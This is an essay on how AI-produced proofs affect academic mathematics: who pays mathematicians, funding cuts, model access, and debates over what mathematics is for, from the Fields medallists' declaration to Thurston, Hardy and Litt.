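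In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) debate whether this could happen if AI could solve every problem without human help. Kontorovich believes that people will still want to learn deep mathematics from other people. He cites the unpopularity of on-screen lessons during the Covid pandemic and the failure of large online courses to replace universities. This evidence supports keeping teachers more than it supports keeping any particular number of research posts, and one survey respondent already finds AI as useful as an adviser.

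Kontorovich thinks that some universities may close their mathematics departments, but that the ones that keep investing in mathematics will do better and others will eventually notice. Koberda worries that this could take decades, and that the tradition might be impossible to restore by then. In the example, after twenty years without newcomers, the field would have 40 experts left, all within twenty years of retirement.

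## Who pays for mathematicians

A field can replace its retiring experts only if someone pays new ones. Most research mathematicians work for universities, which employ them largely to teach and let them spend part of their time on research. Governments, charities and companies pay for much of the remaining research.

### Teaching, grants and gifts

American universities earn money for teaching from tuition fees and, if they are public, from their state. A department that teaches more students can usually argue for more posts. Most students in mathematics courses are studying something else, such as engineering or business, and mathematicians call teaching them service teaching. The Conference Board of the Mathematical Sciences counted about two million enrolments in mathematics courses at American four-year colleges in autumn 2010. Fewer than one in ten were in the advanced courses that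 mathematics students mainly take.

Research grants pay for postdocs, graduate students, conferences and professors' summer salaries. The main source is the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency. Its mathematics division had about $248 million a year before the recent cuts, according to the American Statistical Association's *FY26 NIH, NSF, and AHRQ Budget Developments* (2025). NSF provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at universities across all subjects (Daily Bruin, 2026), but older NSF budget documents put its share in mathematics at around 60 per cent. Mathematicians therefore have few other agencies to turn to.

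Students in England choose their subject before they arrive, so a mathematics department there depends more on attracting its own students. At the 2025–26 home fee of £9,535, a hundred mathematics students bring in almost a million pounds a year, before the university takes its share for buildings and administration. In January 2020 the British government promised an extra £300 million for mathematical research over five years, but it paid out only about £124 million.

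Reliable shares for each source are hard to find in either country, because universities pool their income before they pay salaries.

Much of the philanthropic funding for mathematics comes from finance. Jim Simons, a geometer who became rich by running a hedge fund, co-founded the Simons Foundation. Its dissertation fellowships give doctoral students $30,000 in research support over their fourth and fifth years (Simons Foundation, *Second Class of Simons Dissertation Fellows in Mathematics Announced*, 2026).

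### If engineers stop taking the courses

Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University directs a new NSF institute that helps mathematicians adopt AI and formal proof. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), he asks why academic mathematicians have jobs. He attributes these jobs partly to students who choose to major in mathematics, but he considers service teaching a more substantial reason.

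Avigad then argues that this support is fragile. Students can already get AI to do the kind of homework that mathematicians have set for decades. Lecturers could rely on in-class exams instead, but they would be training engineers to work without tools that every engineer will have. An engineering department could reasonably decide that such a course doesn't prepare its students and stop requiring it. He doesn't expect demand to disappear suddenly, but he warns that "when the bottom falls out, it will be hard to recover".

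Suppose a mathematics department has 40 posts and nine-tenths of its teaching is for students from other departments. If those departments withdraw a third of their students, it loses 30 per cent of its teaching. If posts are cut in proportion, it loses 12 of them, even though nobody has decided that mathematical research is worthless.

Avigad's argument is weaker on what engineers need to learn. The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse without it, and an engineer who can't estimate an answer may not notice that a model has solved the wrong problem. American accreditation rules also require an engineering degree to include at least 30 credit hours of mathematics and basic science. But an engineering department could meet both needs by teaching the mathematics itself, so these are stronger reasons to keep teaching mathematics than to keep employing mathematicians.

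As a remedy, Avigad proposes that mathematicians take an active part in deploying and shaping AI, and teach students to use it wisely without losing core mathematical understanding. He thinks mathematics will "earn its keep" if it helps scientists and engineers use AI well. He wrote this in March 2026, before the summer's results. National enrolment figures don't yet cover the academic year after those results.

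### Could more theorems mean more mathematicians?

*We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, is more hopeful. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), accepts that AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas and that all mathematicians will soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up, but he concludes that many more mathematicians will be needed.

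The argument for paying mathematicians is that people who want to use machine-generated theorems need someone to tell them which ones matter. For instance, a programmer who hears that OpenAI has found a faster Fourier transform needs to know that it saves no time at practical sizes. Such questions will become more common as the number of results grows. Mechanical calculators may have similarly increased the number of human computers, although electronic machines later eliminated most of those jobs. Models could also learn to answer the programmer's question, and a company might prefer to ask an engineer who knows some mathematics.

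Koberda and Kontorovich also debate a harsher case, in which agencies, charities and companies all stop paying people to do mathematical research. Koberda fears the consequences of a large cut in federal money alone, but Kontorovich thinks students' desire for human teachers would be enough to keep mathematicians employed.

In that case tuition, which Avigad thinks is at risk, has to support the whole profession. Kontorovich's argument, however, concerns people who want to learn mathematics for its own sake, while Avigad is worried about the much larger number who take it because another department requires it. If both are right, universities will keep some mathematicians but may employ far fewer.

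### Cuts that AI didn't cause

American mathematicians have already lost a lot of grant money, mainly for political reasons. Between 2013 and the mid-2020s, the NSF's mathematics budget rose by about 13 per cent while prices rose by about a third. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting that budget by 77 per cent, to $56.8 million, for the following year.

Congress largely rejected the cuts proposed for 2026 and gave NSF about $8.75 billion, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). The administration then requested about $4 billion for 2027. FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, reports that this request would cut the directorate that includes mathematics by 67 per cent.

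Even when Congress provides the money, NSF doesn't always award it on time or honour its promises. By 21 May 2025 it had awarded $32 million in mathematics grants, compared with an average of $113 million by that date over the previous ten years. Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* found that NSF had also revoked more than $14 million it had promised. NSF withdrew support for a symposium of the Association for Women in Mathematics four working days before the event. The American Mathematical Society offered $1 million in emergency grants, but its chief executive described them as temporary relief.

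In 2026 NSF again made fewer awards. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, compares the number by early September with the average for 2021–24:

| Field | Fall in number of awards |
|---|---|
| Astronomy | about 50% |
| Materials research | more than 40% |
| Chemistry | more than 30% |
| Mathematics | more than 30% |
| Physics | about 13% |

Mathematics was cut less than astronomy, though one would expect it to be cut more if officials were acting because machines can now do mathematics. The cuts also began in spring 2025, before AI models had reached gold-medal standard even at a contest for school students. Zhang cites a report in *Nature* that attributes the drop across NSF mainly to the White House withholding $1 billion for a project called Grand Research Challenges.

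AI has had more influence on what NSF wants to support. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests $655 million for AI despite the overall cut. *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs (MPS MathSci)* (2026), an NSF call for proposals published in August, offers about $200 million for 400 to 600 awards. It encourages applicants to use AI and formal proof where appropriate, but welcomes foundational research with no promised product.

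Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, told Zhang that ordinary NSF grants mainly pay junior researchers. The cuts therefore fall on the people who have the most to lose from AI, and a student who can't find a postdoc in 2027 may not be able to tell whether the cuts or AI were responsible. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that funders give priority to students and early-career mathematicians.

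### New money for machine mathematics

Some funders have put new money into mathematics because of AI. DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, started a programme called expMath. In *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)*, DARPA says the reason is that "progress in math is slow", partly because people have to break problems into useful lemmas by hand. It wants AI collaborators that can help with this work.

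The first group in DARPA's programme has 13 teams, according to *VIDA Center's Claudio Silva & Chinmay Hegde to Participate in Federal Effort* (NYU VIDA Center, 2026), and the programme runs for three years from January 2026. DARPA hasn't published a total budget, but HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists one award to UCLA worth up to $5.05 million. DARPA designed the programme when the gap between AI and research in pure mathematics was still wide. OpenAI's October release narrowed that gap less than a year into the programme, so some teams may have to change their aims.

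The largest charitable effort is the AI for Math Fund, which the trading firm XTX Markets supports and Renaissance Philanthropy manages. Renaissance Philanthropy says a further $13.5 million brought the fund's total to $31.5 million in March 2026. The first 29 grants totaled $18 million and averaged about $620,000. For 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* offered grants of $100,000 to $1 million and required winners to make their code and data public.

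The fund also offered students $20,000 to $30,000 to spend ten weeks of the summer with one of its teams, similar to what a Simons dissertation fellow receives in research support over two years. The two payments serve different purposes, but a student choosing a subject would almost certainly notice the difference. Most of this money goes to people who build or test tools, so it may do little for a topologist whose grant has ended.

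### Who gets the strong models

AI labs mostly offer academics access to models. In July OpenAI promised free use of its advanced models to 100,000 researchers in science, mathematics and engineering. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that each researcher gets a year of roughly what the $200-a-month plan provides. At that price the offer is worth $240 million, nearly as much as NSF used to spend on mathematics in a year. But the offer covers many subjects, probably costs OpenAI a different amount, and can't be used to pay postdocs.

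OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits the programme to universities with high research activity. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris, which already have plenty of experts to consult, were among the first to get access. A mathematician at a small teaching college can't apply, and neither can an amateur like Liam Price or Wouter van Doorn. OpenAI says it doesn't want the benefits of AI to be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced laboratories, but these rules exclude many of the people with the fewest resources.

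Some academics can use Anthropic's models through a similar local scheme. *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits*, from the University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute, announces a competition for researchers there and at partner institutions. A winner can receive up to $100,000 in credits to spend within a year, enough for more than 41 years of a $200-a-month subscription. Elsewhere, many graduate students and postdocs pay for their own subscriptions.

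Even mathematicians with the best access to AI models can't buy the internal ones that the labs used for their most famous results. There are no good figures yet on how access varies between countries or types of university, so it is unclear how serious the inequality is.

### Moving to a company

Some mathematicians have gone to work for the firms that build the models. Ken Ono, a number theorist who held an endowed chair at the University of Virginia, took leave to become founding mathematician at Axiom Math, a company run by his former student Carina Hong. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ono says his salary is similar to his previous one, but he also has shares in the company, which investors valued at $1.6 billion. He explains to engineers how mathematicians work. He had wondered whether he would serve science better by writing 20 more papers that only specialists would read.

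Jacob Tsimerman also took a leave of absence from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI (Hemmadi, 2026). He will be scientific director of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute as well. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* said in the summer that he was leaving the university, but Hemmadi's account is later and more precise.

A professor on leave can come back, which makes the move less risky. But the university usually can't give the post to anyone else in the meantime, and students lose an adviser. Ono, for example, has supervised 35 doctorates. Nobody seems to have counted the moves systematically, and a few well-known departures don't show how many people have left.

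Companies could also employ some of the young mathematicians who can't find university posts, but they pay for mathematics that helps their business. Axiom, for example, develops tools that check proofs, and similar tools could eventually check computer code, which may be very profitable. A company has much less reason to pay someone to spend five years understanding a proof that is already known to be correct.

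### A subscription or a postdoc?

If a department's only product is theorems, AI subscriptions may look like a bargain to university administrators compared with a postdoc. Suppose a postdoc costs $91,000 a year, with $70,000 in salary and $21,000 in benefits. For the same money, the department could buy almost 38 subscriptions at $200 a month, or $2,400 a year each.

Serious use of AI can cost more than this sum. In Nature's *AI bills can be as big as a postdoc salary*, the researcher James Zou says he has spent "well over US$100,000" on AI. In the second round of First Proof, one attempt at a question cost up to $951, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used several million dollars' worth of computing. Subscriptions are cheap partly because they limit use, and the companies can raise their prices later.

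The comparison also treats the postdoc and the model as alternatives, although somebody has to choose the model's problems and judge its answers. A fairer comparison is between a department with a postdoc who uses the model and a department with only the model. Many American postdocs also teach. If this postdoc teaches three courses and a temporary lecturer costs $8,000 per course, the department must spend $24,000 of its saving on replacements.

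Baker (2026) says in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that mathematicians' value to society lies both in their theorems and in training the next generation to think critically. He adds that mathematicians have long used one as a proxy for the other. An administrator who counts only theorems is using a measure that universities learned from mathematicians.

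The postdoc is also learning to be a professor, and this training is the hardest item to budget for. The department that pays for it usually doesn't benefit, because most postdocs take their next job elsewhere. So each university can save money by leaving the training to others, even if all of them will want to hire experienced mathematicians ten years later. Federal grants and charitable fellowships help by paying for people whom no single department has enough reason to train. NSF's cuts therefore make the subscription more tempting, even though AI didn't cause the cuts.

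## What mathematics is for when results are cheap

An administrator choosing between a postdoc and a set of subscriptions has to assume something about what the postdoc is for. Mathematicians had rarely needed to agree on this. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists gave an answer in a published declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the text, whose signatories include Tao, Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska.

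### The medallists' declaration and its critics

The medallists write that AI companies and mathematicians have "severely misaligned" goals. The companies want famous problems solved because they use them as benchmarks. Mathematicians want conceptual understanding, for which solving problems is "only a tool and proxy". A solution used to be a sure sign of a new insight, which other people then discussed and simplified for years until it reached the textbooks. The medallists fear that faster and faster mass production of answers could "destroy fertile ground", because nobody would develop the ideas behind them.

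Fermat's Last Theorem shows how the proxy worked. In a panel discussion at the Philadelphia congress, published as Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich said that the question itself has "no consequences whatsoever in the universe". But it led people to notice that factorization into primes is not always unique. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 breaks into primes in only one way, as 2 × 3. If one also allows multiples of √−5, then 6 is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of the four factors breaks down further. In 1847 a similar failure ruined Gabriel Lamé's attempted proof of Fermat's theorem. Ernst Kummer restored unique factorization by adding "ideal" numbers, and Richard Dedekind turned these into the concept of an ideal, which algebraists now use for problems unrelated to Fermat's theorem.

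Tim Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began by taking differences of cubes, then differences of those differences, and found the rule behind the column of 6s in the human computers' tables. Taking differences of nth powers n times makes every entry n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He got no closer to a proof, but he understood difference sequences much better when he later studied them at school.

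Gowers accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve, but he disagrees about the goal. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, others seek understanding to solve problems, and many are somewhere in between. Gowers didn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, and himself, that they had the wrong temperament.

Once a machine can solve a problem, mathematicians who were working on it as a way to understand the mathematics can still study the machine's proof, though they have lost one means of learning. Those who wanted to solve it themselves have lost their goal, and with it much of their reason for acquiring the understanding.

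Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, also accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he replies that people have always changed their standards for what counts as understanding, or as a proof. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, and mathematicians later accepted computer-assisted proofs and a classification of finite simple groups that no one person can fully understand. They also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested.

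History supports Nguyen up to a point. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) quotes a 1964 letter in which the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel complained that Serge Lang's abstract style had made Siegel's own work "unintelligible". Siegel compared Lang to a pig rooting up a beautiful garden and feared that mathematics would perish before the end of the century. Instead, students learned the new style and it became normal. But Lang understood what he had written, and mathematicians who use a theorem without studying its proof can usually rely on somebody else who has studied it. Nobody yet understands the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

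M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, wrote the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. By then, more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration. He completely agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But universities count papers, and he finds it strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to demand changes in what the profession rewards.

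### Human understanding

William Thurston's 1994 essay gives the fullest version of the medallists' answer. Thurston proposed asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics instead of how they prove theorems. His example was the derivative, a basic idea of calculus. One can think of it as the slope of a curve, speed at an instant, a rule that turns x² into 2x, or what one sees when looking at the curve through a stronger and stronger microscope. These all give the same answers, but someone who thinks of the slope can see at once that the derivative is zero at the top of a smooth hill, which someone who knows only the rule would have to calculate.

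In 2010 Thurston told an undergraduate who feared having nothing to contribute, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis takes this as his motto in *The fall of the theorem economy*. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue.

In 1999 Yehuda Rav tested a similar view by imagining a computer called PYTHIAGORA that could instantly tell whether any statement was true. Mathematicians who wanted only the truth could check their conjectures with it and never prove anything. Rav thought they would lose a great deal, because proofs contain methods and connections that a one-word answer doesn't. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, notes that this machine now looks rather modest, since AI models supply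 proofs too. Rav's argument is still a good reason to want proofs, but no longer a reason for people to find them.

Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", because the world is full of things that people don't fully understand. This is a serious objection if someone else is paying for the understanding. People can use a theorem without knowing anything about its author, but they benefit from the author's understanding only if the author teaches them or uses it on their behalf.

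### Beauty and craft

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy defended mathematics as an art. He compared mathematicians to painters and poets, and thought ugly mathematics had no permanent place in the world. One of his examples of beauty was Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying together any finite list of primes and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

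Hardy admired proofs that were unexpected, inevitable and economical, and he found checking lists of cases dull. By this standard, the proof of the four-colour theorem is ugly. Hardy also counted professional pride among a mathematician's motives, so the skill of making a proof mattered to him as well as the proof itself.

Enayat adds that people value a theorem partly for its history, which they preserve in names such as "Noether's theorem". Enayat calls this quality "aura", a term from the critic Walter Benjamin. A proof produced by a mixture of models, formal libraries and institutions may have no traceable history and no recognizable person behind it.

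A proof can be beautiful whoever finds it, and readers can enjoy one of Euclid's proofs without having discovered it. Beauty is therefore a reason to read mathematics, but only the craft is a reason to make it oneself. The craft is harder to enjoy when, as Avigad observes, ChatGPT can deliver an answer in seconds. It also has little of a public to support it. Enayat points out that art has an audience far beyond artists, while the audience for research mathematics is mostly other experts.

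### Results that others can use

Hardy was glad that his subject seemed useless. He wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, or was likely to for many years. *Math after AI* gives public-key cryptography and GPS as counterexamples, and concludes that people can't predict which directions will have practical uses.

Avigad thinks mathematicians tell "only a half-truth" when they say abstract questions are interesting in their own right. In his view, much of the appeal of mathematics comes from ways of thinking that also help in science and engineering. The main danger he sees is that mathematics will lose much of its legitimacy if people in other fields turn to AI instead. An engineer who asks a model whether a bridge will sway in the wind may never learn which theorem the answer depends on.

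Avigad's remedy is for mathematicians to build better tools themselves. He points out that language models reason inefficiently, and imagines teaching one to multiply large numbers by writing out every digit it carries. Mathematicians have always been good at finding concepts and notation that save this kind of work. This has become less of a human speciality since he wrote in August, because in October an OpenAI model found such a saving in matrix multiplication.

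### A community that decides what matters

Akshay Venkatesh told the Philadelphia panel that he thinks of mathematics as storytelling, with proofs as "part of the grammar". He explores a landscape and looks for a way to describe it that will interest his colleagues. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, compared Fermat's Last Theorem with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Both are old, famous and easy to state, but Vakil finds Goldbach far less interesting because Fermat belongs to a much richer story. On this view, people who know the subject have to judge a result's importance, and they can't do so from its difficulty alone.

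The number theorist Michael Harris argued in his 2015 book *Mathematics without Apologies* that the importance of a research programme depends partly on the standing, or "charisma", of the people associated with it.

Braverman takes this idea furthest, arguing that most true theorems have no direct practical use, so they matter only because people value them, and mathematicians are entitled to change what they value. If someone invented alchemy, nobody would accuse appraisers of unfairly changing their standards when they valued gold much lower. A machine may help people explore and evaluate questions, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*".

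A community that judges its own work can also become complacent or favour its friends. Bessis dislikes the old habit of rewarding only theorems, but he concedes that it protected mathematicians from this, because outsiders could recognize a hard theorem as evidence. Kontorovich was happy that mathematicians don't rely on citation counts, but he described having to assure a dean that a candidate is very good and offer papers that the dean won't understand. If the theorems in those papers are no longer strong evidence of the candidate's ability, the dean has to rely on the community's word.

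### Concepts and definitions

In April 2026, David Bessis, who left academic research to found a machine-learning company, described mathematics as an economy in which people create value by inventing concepts but get jobs by proving theorems. The hard part of one of his best theorems was finding a framework in which he could easily state it. Once he had the right definitions, the proof was straightforward. He then used one of the definitions to solve a well-known conjecture in his field. Bessis jokes that the David who solved the conjecture is a "social parasite" of the much better mathematician who wrote the definitions, but solving it permanently raised his standing.

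This system worked because people could rarely solve a big conjecture without a new concept. Bessis warned that AI would break that link. He imagined a company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could understand, although he didn't expect exactly that to happen. Seven months later, Levent Alpöge posted one with 17 million lines.

Bessis wants mathematicians to tell the public that they have always sought concepts and understanding. He quotes Peter Scholze, who says he cares most about definitions. Scholze took months to find the name "diamonds" for one of his ideas, and another two or three years to write down the correct definition.

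But Scholze also says that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought. Mathematicians have to find problems that can't be solved without a new concept, as Kummer did. If models solve the problems first, people may never notice that a concept was missing. Models may also be able to find some new concepts through the kind of search they already do well. Bessis's best idea turned out to be essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics, and he thinks a good language model might have spotted the similarity early on.

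### Refusing AI, or planning for its success

In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026) argues that mathematicians shouldn't use AI at all. Weinreich begins with an experiment by Ronnie Cheng, who had finished a combinatorics paper but not yet released it. Cheng gave the problem to an AI system called Danus, which found an equivalent proof without having seen the paper.

Weinreich refuses because mathematicians value the practice of mathematics more than its results. They invite one another to talk about whatever they last proved, however unimportant, and they prize the hardest problems partly because these give people more to do. A paper certifies that its author has practised mathematics and come to understand something completely. A paper written by a model certifies nothing, and the mathematician who would have written it misses the understanding that comes from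 writing.

He compares people who pass on AI-generated mathematics to a novice who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is guaranteed either one win and one loss or two draws, but nobody would be impressed by the win.

*Math after AI* objects that anyone who cares about applications can't ignore discoveries made with AI. Weinreich makes a fair point that it is "difficult to see why a human should be paid to prompt a ...", but refusing to use AI doesn't solve the problem of salaries either, because a university that wants theorems can run the model even if its mathematicians won't.

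His most useful proposal, which would work even if they don't refuse, is for journals to let anyone who shows that they understand a paper as well as its author become a co-owner, even years after publication. Explaining one paper in full might take as long as a graduate course, but a hiring committee could learn a great deal from a candidate who had done it. Etingof and Gerovitch would go further and give up the "ownership culture" of priority and publication records.

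In *A beginning for mathematics*, Daniel Litt (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that machines will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics. He argues that proving theorems can never have been the real goal, because a very simple program that applied the rules of logic to the standard axioms forever would eventually prove every theorem that follows from them, and almost none would interest anyone. Litt thinks mathematicians are trying to produce and understand good mathematics, and to produce good mathematicians. He cares more about preserving learning seminars, chance conversations and students knocking on professors' doors than about preserving journals.

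Litt expects an "incredible, wonderful explosion of mathematics" and more need for human mathematicians than ever, if people value human understanding. A month earlier he had given a much gloomier talk, *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), about a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though machines have become superhuman at mathematics. He blames the design of academic institutions for the stall, and thinks something like it could happen by default if they don't adapt.

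His hopeful case depends heavily on that "if". Mathematicians who value understanding will have plenty to understand, but other people may not pay them to do it.

### Can models choose questions and form concepts?

Jacob Tsimerman's forecast is close to Litt's assumption. According to a report carried by Sina Finance in October 2026, Tsimerman expects AI to surpass human mathematicians in every respect within two years. Maxim Kontsevich, another Fields medallist, responded that nobody can say, though the progress of the past few months had amazed him. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, reports that Tsimerman began to accept only students who worked with AI because he didn't know what would become of mathematics.

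Models can prove theorems, but there is much less evidence about whether they can choose good questions or invent useful concepts. Nobody seems to have measured this systematically. First Proof could grade its answers because the person who set each question already had a proof. A definition can't be graded this way, and mathematicians may need decades to find out how useful it is. Bessis has proposed that experts judge such things on an openly subjective scale of mathematical intelligence from 1 to 10.

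So far there are mostly opinions on this question. In September Litt wrote that models "arguably underperform us" at building theories, asking questions and writing exposition. A summary of his views in Li and Litt (2026, in *Daniel Litt*) also lists intuition. Litt, who has worked with these models for years, advises against building careers on whatever they still do badly, because universities change more slowly than models improve.

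Explanation is already less exclusively human than the rest. Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample was one of the first good explanations of an AI result. According to Weinreich, Tao disclosed that the account reported ideas an AI model had generated.

The results themselves give some indirect evidence. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers noted in August that almost all the most celebrated results were counterexamples, though he stressed that models could also prove difficult statements. That pattern ended in the autumn with proofs of local smoothing, the matrix multiplication exponent and the Riemann hypothesis. The long chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof is probably the best candidate for a new concept from a machine, since Claude proposed it and a company has already used it for other number systems.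 But people posed all three problems, and Alpöge chose the setting in which Claude found the idea.

The Philadelphia panel disagreed about how long people would keep an advantage. Vakil argued that a model can improve at anything it has enough examples of, while research students learn to deal with situations unlike any they have seen. He offered to bet $20 that no AI would write a Pulitzer-winning novel within three years. Steven Strogatz, one of the hosts, thought people would have better taste than AI only in the short term.

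Kontorovich described a harder test, which Peter Sarnak of Princeton has popularized. A machine would start with the rules of logic and no human mathematics, much as the self-taught AlphaGo started with only the rules of Go, and researchers would see whether it ever proved Fermat's Last Theorem. It would presumably have to invent something like ideals on the way. An easier test would be to show specialists unlabeled questions from people and models and ask which they would most like to work on. This would show whether models can pose questions that appeal to today's specialists, but not whether those questions would be fruitful.

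### If machines did all of it better

Strogatz asked the panel to suppose that machines could solve problems, ask interesting questions and explain mathematics better than people, and wondered whether it would still be fun. Suppose that they could build better theories too. The answers to the question of what mathematics is for then come out differently:

| Purpose | Still a reason to do mathematics? | Still a reason to pay people for it? |
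|---|---|---|
| Human understanding | Yes | Partly, for education and for keeping control of machines |
| Beauty and craft | Yes | For a few, if patrons or audiences want it |
| Results that others can use | Hardly | Hardly, because machines would supply them |
| A community that decides what matters | Yes, for its members | Not by itself |
| New concepts | Yes, to understand them | No, if people only want the concepts |

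Venkatesh answered Strogatz by recalling that when he started graduate school, he met people who were much better at mathematics than he was, and he was still happy to spend his life on it. This is a good answer about enjoyment, but those people could each work on only a few problems at a time, so they left plenty for him to prove. A company that can run 10,000 copies of a model could work on many more problems at once, so it wouldn't have to leave any for mathematicians.

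Kontorovich tells his students that a forklift is the right tool for loading heavy pallets onto a truck but the wrong one for lifting weights at the gym. The example also explains why the two columns of the table differ. A warehouse wants its pallets moved and will pay for whatever moves them most cheaply. People lift weights for the effect on themselves, so no machine can do it for them, and they pay the gym rather than being paid. Mathematicians used to get both kinds of value from the same work. Proving a theorem gave them understanding and pleasure, and the public paid them because it wanted theorems and people trained to prove them.

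*Math after AI* offers one reason to keep paying people to do research. Pure mathematics can take decades to prove useful, so even if machines did it just as well, nobody could confirm this soon, and replacing mathematicians would be a gamble. This argument works only while people can't be sure that machines are better, but that uncertainty could easily last for the length of a career.

Whether or not this doubt is justified, Braverman argues that if machines do most of the thinking, people can't govern them by accepting whatever they produce. So he wants mathematicians, and many other people who are comfortable with numbers, throughout industry, government and daily life as "defense in depth". Even if machines explain everything well, somebody still has to notice when a persuasive explanation is wrong.

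This is a stronger argument for teaching mathematics widely than for paying people to study theta lifts, and someone trained in statistics or computer security might be more useful in many of these jobs. Braverman replies in part that a community can judge mathematics credibly only if many of its members do mathematics. He also thinks that few outsiders seriously complain about the cost, since the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians. At $150,000 each, they would cost $1.2 billion a year, or about $3.50 per American. That would be a small amount to pay to keep such people available, provided that research is part of what makes them good at these jobs.

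People have funded mathematics for its beauty before, but they supported only a few mathematicians at a time. *Math after AI* notes that the Abbasid caliphs supported al-Khwarizmi, that the Medici supported Galileo, and that Fermat worked as a lawyer. States began to pay for pure research only after royal academies appeared in the seventeenth century. Mathematics can survive without thousands of salaried researchers, as it did for most of its history, but few people had the chance to do it during that time.

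Venkatesh hopes that mathematicians will now embrace their subject as one of the humanities. He thinks they have presented it as a science since the Second World War because science gets more funding. It does get more, and in 2024 the US National Endowment for the Humanities received $207 million for all its subjects, less than NSF used to spend on mathematics alone. Most university historians and philosophers earn their living mainly by teaching. A mathematics department that justified itself the same way would need many more students who choose mathematics for its own sake than American departments now have.
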